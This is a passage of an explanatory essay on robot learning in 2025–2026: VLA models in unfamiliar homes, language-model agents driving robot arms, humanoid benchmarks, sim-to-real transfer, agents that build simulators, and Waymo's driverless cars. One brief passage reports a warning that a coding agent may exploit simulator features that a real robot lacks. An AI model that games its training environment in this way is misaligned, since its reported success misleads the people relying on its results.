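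### Unseen homes and new tasks

In the best-known test in unfamiliar homes, in 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence had a robot running its model π0.5 clean kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were absent from the training data. That data included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing such work, in roughly 100 places, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as different robots and the web. In the company's tests, a model trained in about 100 places did about as well in a new home as one also trained on data from that home. π0.5 still made frequent mistakes. In Google DeepMind's own tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings, also reported in 2025, its Gemini Robotics model scored more than twice as high as rival VLAs.

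Doing a familiar task in a new kitchen, however, is different from doing a new task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that learned policies still need demonstrations for each new task, and that they don't by themselves choose what to do next, check the result or recover from a failure. One response is to give those jobs to a general-purpose language model. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, went further and let a general agent control a real robot throughout, with no training for the task or the setting. The agent looks at images, writes programs, issues motion commands and changes its plan when something goes wrong. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations, which included precise placement and soft objects.

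Another such system, RAX, comes from researchers at Harvard, Nvidia and other institutions. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *清华姚班、哈佛学霸，让机器人自己写代码、练技能，终于不用人手把手带了* (2026) that its agent took 44 minutes and wrote 23 analysis scripts before it first grasped anything in a task that involved putting a banana into an air fryer. Once it had found a sequence that worked, it saved the sequence as a program the robot could run quickly. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. This is much closer to how a person learns to use a new appliance than to training on thousands of demonstrations, although a person learns much faster.

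Independent tests give a more mixed picture. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked above specialised robot models on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks built by academics. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (2026) explains that Astra did well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly on precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths. The ranking therefore depended on how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

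In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for crossing a warehouse and aced the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If it succeeded in all ten attempts at each of those four tasks, it completed only 21 of the other 60. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they got only five dishes onto the dishwasher rack in 90 trials. The models that got a box onto a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

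Speed and cost matter too. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164 per attempt. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, and the time fell to four minutes and the cost to $13. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the software connecting the model to the arms, as it did with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Even the improved system is still far too slow and expensive for practical use on this task.

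Accounts differ on whether Astra succeeded without relevant training. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* (December 2026) describes it as a language model that wasn't designed to interact with the physical world. The roboticist Kyle Vedder writes that its pretraining included video from people's point of view and recordings of remotely operated robots. If Vedder is right, Astra's success shows how well training on such data transfers to new tasks, but is weaker evidence of what a model can do without that training.

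### What carries over from simulation

Simulation is the obvious way around the shortage, since a simulated arm costs almost nothing to run, never wears out and resets instantly. Goldberg accepts that it works well for flying, walking and even backflips. Developers usually vary the simulated weight and friction at random, so the robot learns to walk in a way that doesn't depend on their exact values.

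Handling objects is much harder to simulate than walking, where a robot can correct a slightly wrong step with the next one. Handling depends on tiny changes of shape and on friction between surfaces that nobody can measure fully. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.

An MIT experiment measured the difference between simulation and reality for robots that AI agents had designed. According to the Russian report *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026), four agents produced 12,774 designs for crossing an obstacle course. Researchers built 135 that had passed in simulation, and 66% of them passed in reality. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears disengaged, even though the team had adjusted the simulator to match real measurements. Some drop was also likely because choosing winners from thousands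 of simulated trials favours designs that happen to benefit from the simulator's errors.

The agents could then watch videos of the failures and change either the robot or the simulator. On the two easier difficulty levels, this raised real-world success from 73% to 93%. So correcting much of the error took only a modest amount of real experience, far less than learning everything in the real world would take.

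Transfer also depends on what a system learns in simulation. A network that maps pixels directly to motor commands may come to rely on details of the simulated picture. *CaP-X* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes short programs, which call the same tools for seeing and moving in simulation and in reality. On a real arm, the model lifted a cube 84% of the time and stacked cubes 76% of the time. This approach makes transfer easier because the model only has to learn how to combine the tools, while engineers do the hardest part, which is making the tools work with a real camera and motors.

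Developers can also train a network, called a world model, to act as the simulator by predicting what the robot's surroundings will do next. NVIDIA's version replaces the equations for motion and contact, and its estimate of a four-legged robot's total reward over 1,000 steps was off by less than 0.1%. It can also keep learning from real data. But the accuracy result is again for walking, and a world model can be unreliable about kinds of contact missing from its training data.

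### Agents that build the practice ground

Building a realistic simulation used to take specialists a long time. In 2026 several groups used coding agents to do it. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) had agents create, inspect and repair 25 simulations containing 200 training environments, including some with liquids and cloth. Training that drew on information inside the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have, raised the success rate of the robot model π0.5 from 0% to 53%.

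Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie, Goldberg and others developed a related method in *GaP* (2026), short for graph-as-policy. Given an instruction such as making popcorn, agents split the job into skills like turning a knob or picking up a pan, and connect them in a graph, a kind of flow chart the robot can execute. The agents test the graph in simulation, change whatever fails, and then send it to the real robot. People can read and check the graph, which they can't do with the weights of a VLA.

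*AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, describes a demonstration in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave Astra a video of a real robot and access to simulation software. Within an hour, Astra had built a simulation of the task that included how the sponge deforms, and a program developed in the simulation worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over, so the researchers used the video of that failure to improve the simulation.

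This reverses the usual order, since the agent builds a practice environment after it is given the task. The approach removes much of the labour that Patel thought would slow the training of computer-using agents, and it makes some tasks repeatable that weren't before. It still needs a measurable result. Parts of GaP also assume known object models and fixed arms, as *TAMPAgent* (2026) points out, and a cluttered kitchen has neither.

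Goldberg has become considerably more enthusiastic since his editorial. In Alto Adige's *Al via i programmi di IA per controllare i robot* (2026), he calls the approach a true paradigm shift that reduces the need for both data and hand-written programs. The clearest commercial result so far is more modest. Ambi used the method to analyse its sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. 科技日报 reports that, in tests, an updated robot could sort over 15,000 more parcels a year, and that the update has reached about 30% of the company's American fleet. By Ambi's totals, its machines process about 600 parcels an hour, so the gain equals about 25 hours of work per robot per year, or a little over 1% for a machine that runs a single shift.

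The most careful comparison with learning from demonstrations uses Push-T, a standard exercise in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026), in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, asked Anthropic's agent Claude Code to solve it without demonstrations. The agent found a simulator online, experimented with how the block slides and wrote a controller that succeeded in all 200 test runs. A diffusion policy trained on 200 human demonstrations succeeded in 62.5% of runs. The agent's controller had an advantage because it received the block's exact position, while the diffusion policy had to work from images. A later version of the controller that worked from images too succeeded in 97.2% of runs.

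The agent then extended its method to all 26 letters, and over three rounds its success rate rose from 47.1% to 99.4%. In the last round it chose which letters to practise and read the simulator's source code to find faults. The project took about 221 hours and cost $1,500 to $2,000. The agent had replaced demonstrations with many cheap attempts, all in simulation. Xie and colleagues warn that an agent treats its simulator as the complete truth about a task and may exploit features that a real robot doesn't have.

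A project at Nvidia ran the trials on real robot arms instead. Teams of up to eight coding agents tested their own ideas and rewrote the control code when something went wrong. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* (2026) reports up to 99% success at tasks such as Push-T, sorting pins and cutting cable ties, but adds that the real world is still far harder than simulation. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* explains that the 99% figure allows up to eight attempts per subtask. If the attempts were independent, a 44% success rate on each would be enough to reach 99%.

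Rewards are easier to automate in simulation, because the program has the exact position of every object. In 2023 NVIDIA found that rewards written by GPT-4 worked better than expert-written ones on over 80% of simulated tasks. On a real robot, a model usually has to judge success from video. *Better reward models for robots* compares three sources of reward for teaching a robot to open a drawer. The trained robot succeeded 90% of the time when people assigned the rewards, 80% with a specialised reward model and 45% with Google's general robotics model. Unreliable rewards can thus lower a robot's success rate as much as a poor simulator can.

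### Will robots follow language models?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robotics will go through the same three stages as language models: imitating whatever data is available, imitating carefully chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. Language models trained only by imitation gave confident wrong answers, he says, because their training never included the consequences of their mistakes. Robots are now between the first two stages and have the same weakness. He expects the final stage to work by copying real scenes into conventional simulators, training there, and then returning to the real robot.

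Vedder admits that robotics is "science rich and data poor", and the analogy with language models is weakest here. Each new web page gave language models something they hadn't seen, at almost no cost, and reinforcement learning on text needs no simulator. Roboticists have to pay for their data and have only approximate simulators of contact. The Push-T and sponge experiments support Vedder's proposed route, but only for single tasks with few objects.

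The sceptics mostly dispute the timing. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and Brooks's forecast depends on what companies choose to measure. Even a capable model would leave practical obstacles. One roboticist told ChinaTalk that solving the "robot brain" would be only about 20% of the way to real impact. A robot that does a job 500 times a day and succeeds 99% of the time still fails five times a day on average. Unexpected conditions also cause failures. One company's robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a carpet with unusually high friction.

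### Driverless cars

Driving has tested learning machines in public for longer than any other physical task. The action space is tiny, since a car only steers, accelerates and brakes, and it has to avoid objects rather than handle them. The goal is clear and changes little between trips. But nobody can list in advance everything that people, animals and other vehicles will do on a city street.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company measured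 its own performance, but it used crash reports that regulators require. There isn't yet enough data to compare deaths reliably, because at the national rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles.

Patel contrasts this with a teenager, who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so his ratio implies at least 93 million hours of driving. At 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 127 million miles would take only about 6 million hours. He must therefore be including simulated driving or data from Tesla's customers, but he gives no breakdown.

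Teenage learners and Waymo's cars also reach different standards. Twenty hours may be enough to pass a test, but new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and no company could run a taxi fleet at a beginner's accident rate. Much of Waymo's data is used to learn to handle rare events, which a teenager hasn't met either. Patel is still probably right that people learn the basics from far less data. But what matters for the claim is that a company could collect the data, because cars earn money while they record it and one car's experience can improve the whole fleet.

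Waymo's cars still operate only in areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff advise them when they meet something unfamiliar. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped in the road. Waymo said the cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff to confirm, and the blackout produced more requests than staff could answer quickly.

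These restrictions are evidence against the claim that driving is solved. They don't support the strict version of the claim that training works only where data can describe the possible inputs comprehensively. Even within its boundary, a car meets new combinations of events every day, such as a child running into the road, that no map can show, and there is no one inside to take over. The boundary keeps the kinds of event familiar, so a car trained in Phoenix doesn't suddenly face a blizzard or unfamiliar traffic laws. We could tell whether the cars' skill is narrow or general by measuring how much new mapping, driving and remote help each additional city requires. If that amount keeps falling, the boundary is mainly a safety precaution, but if it stays the same, the cars have learned particular places more than they have learned to drive in general.
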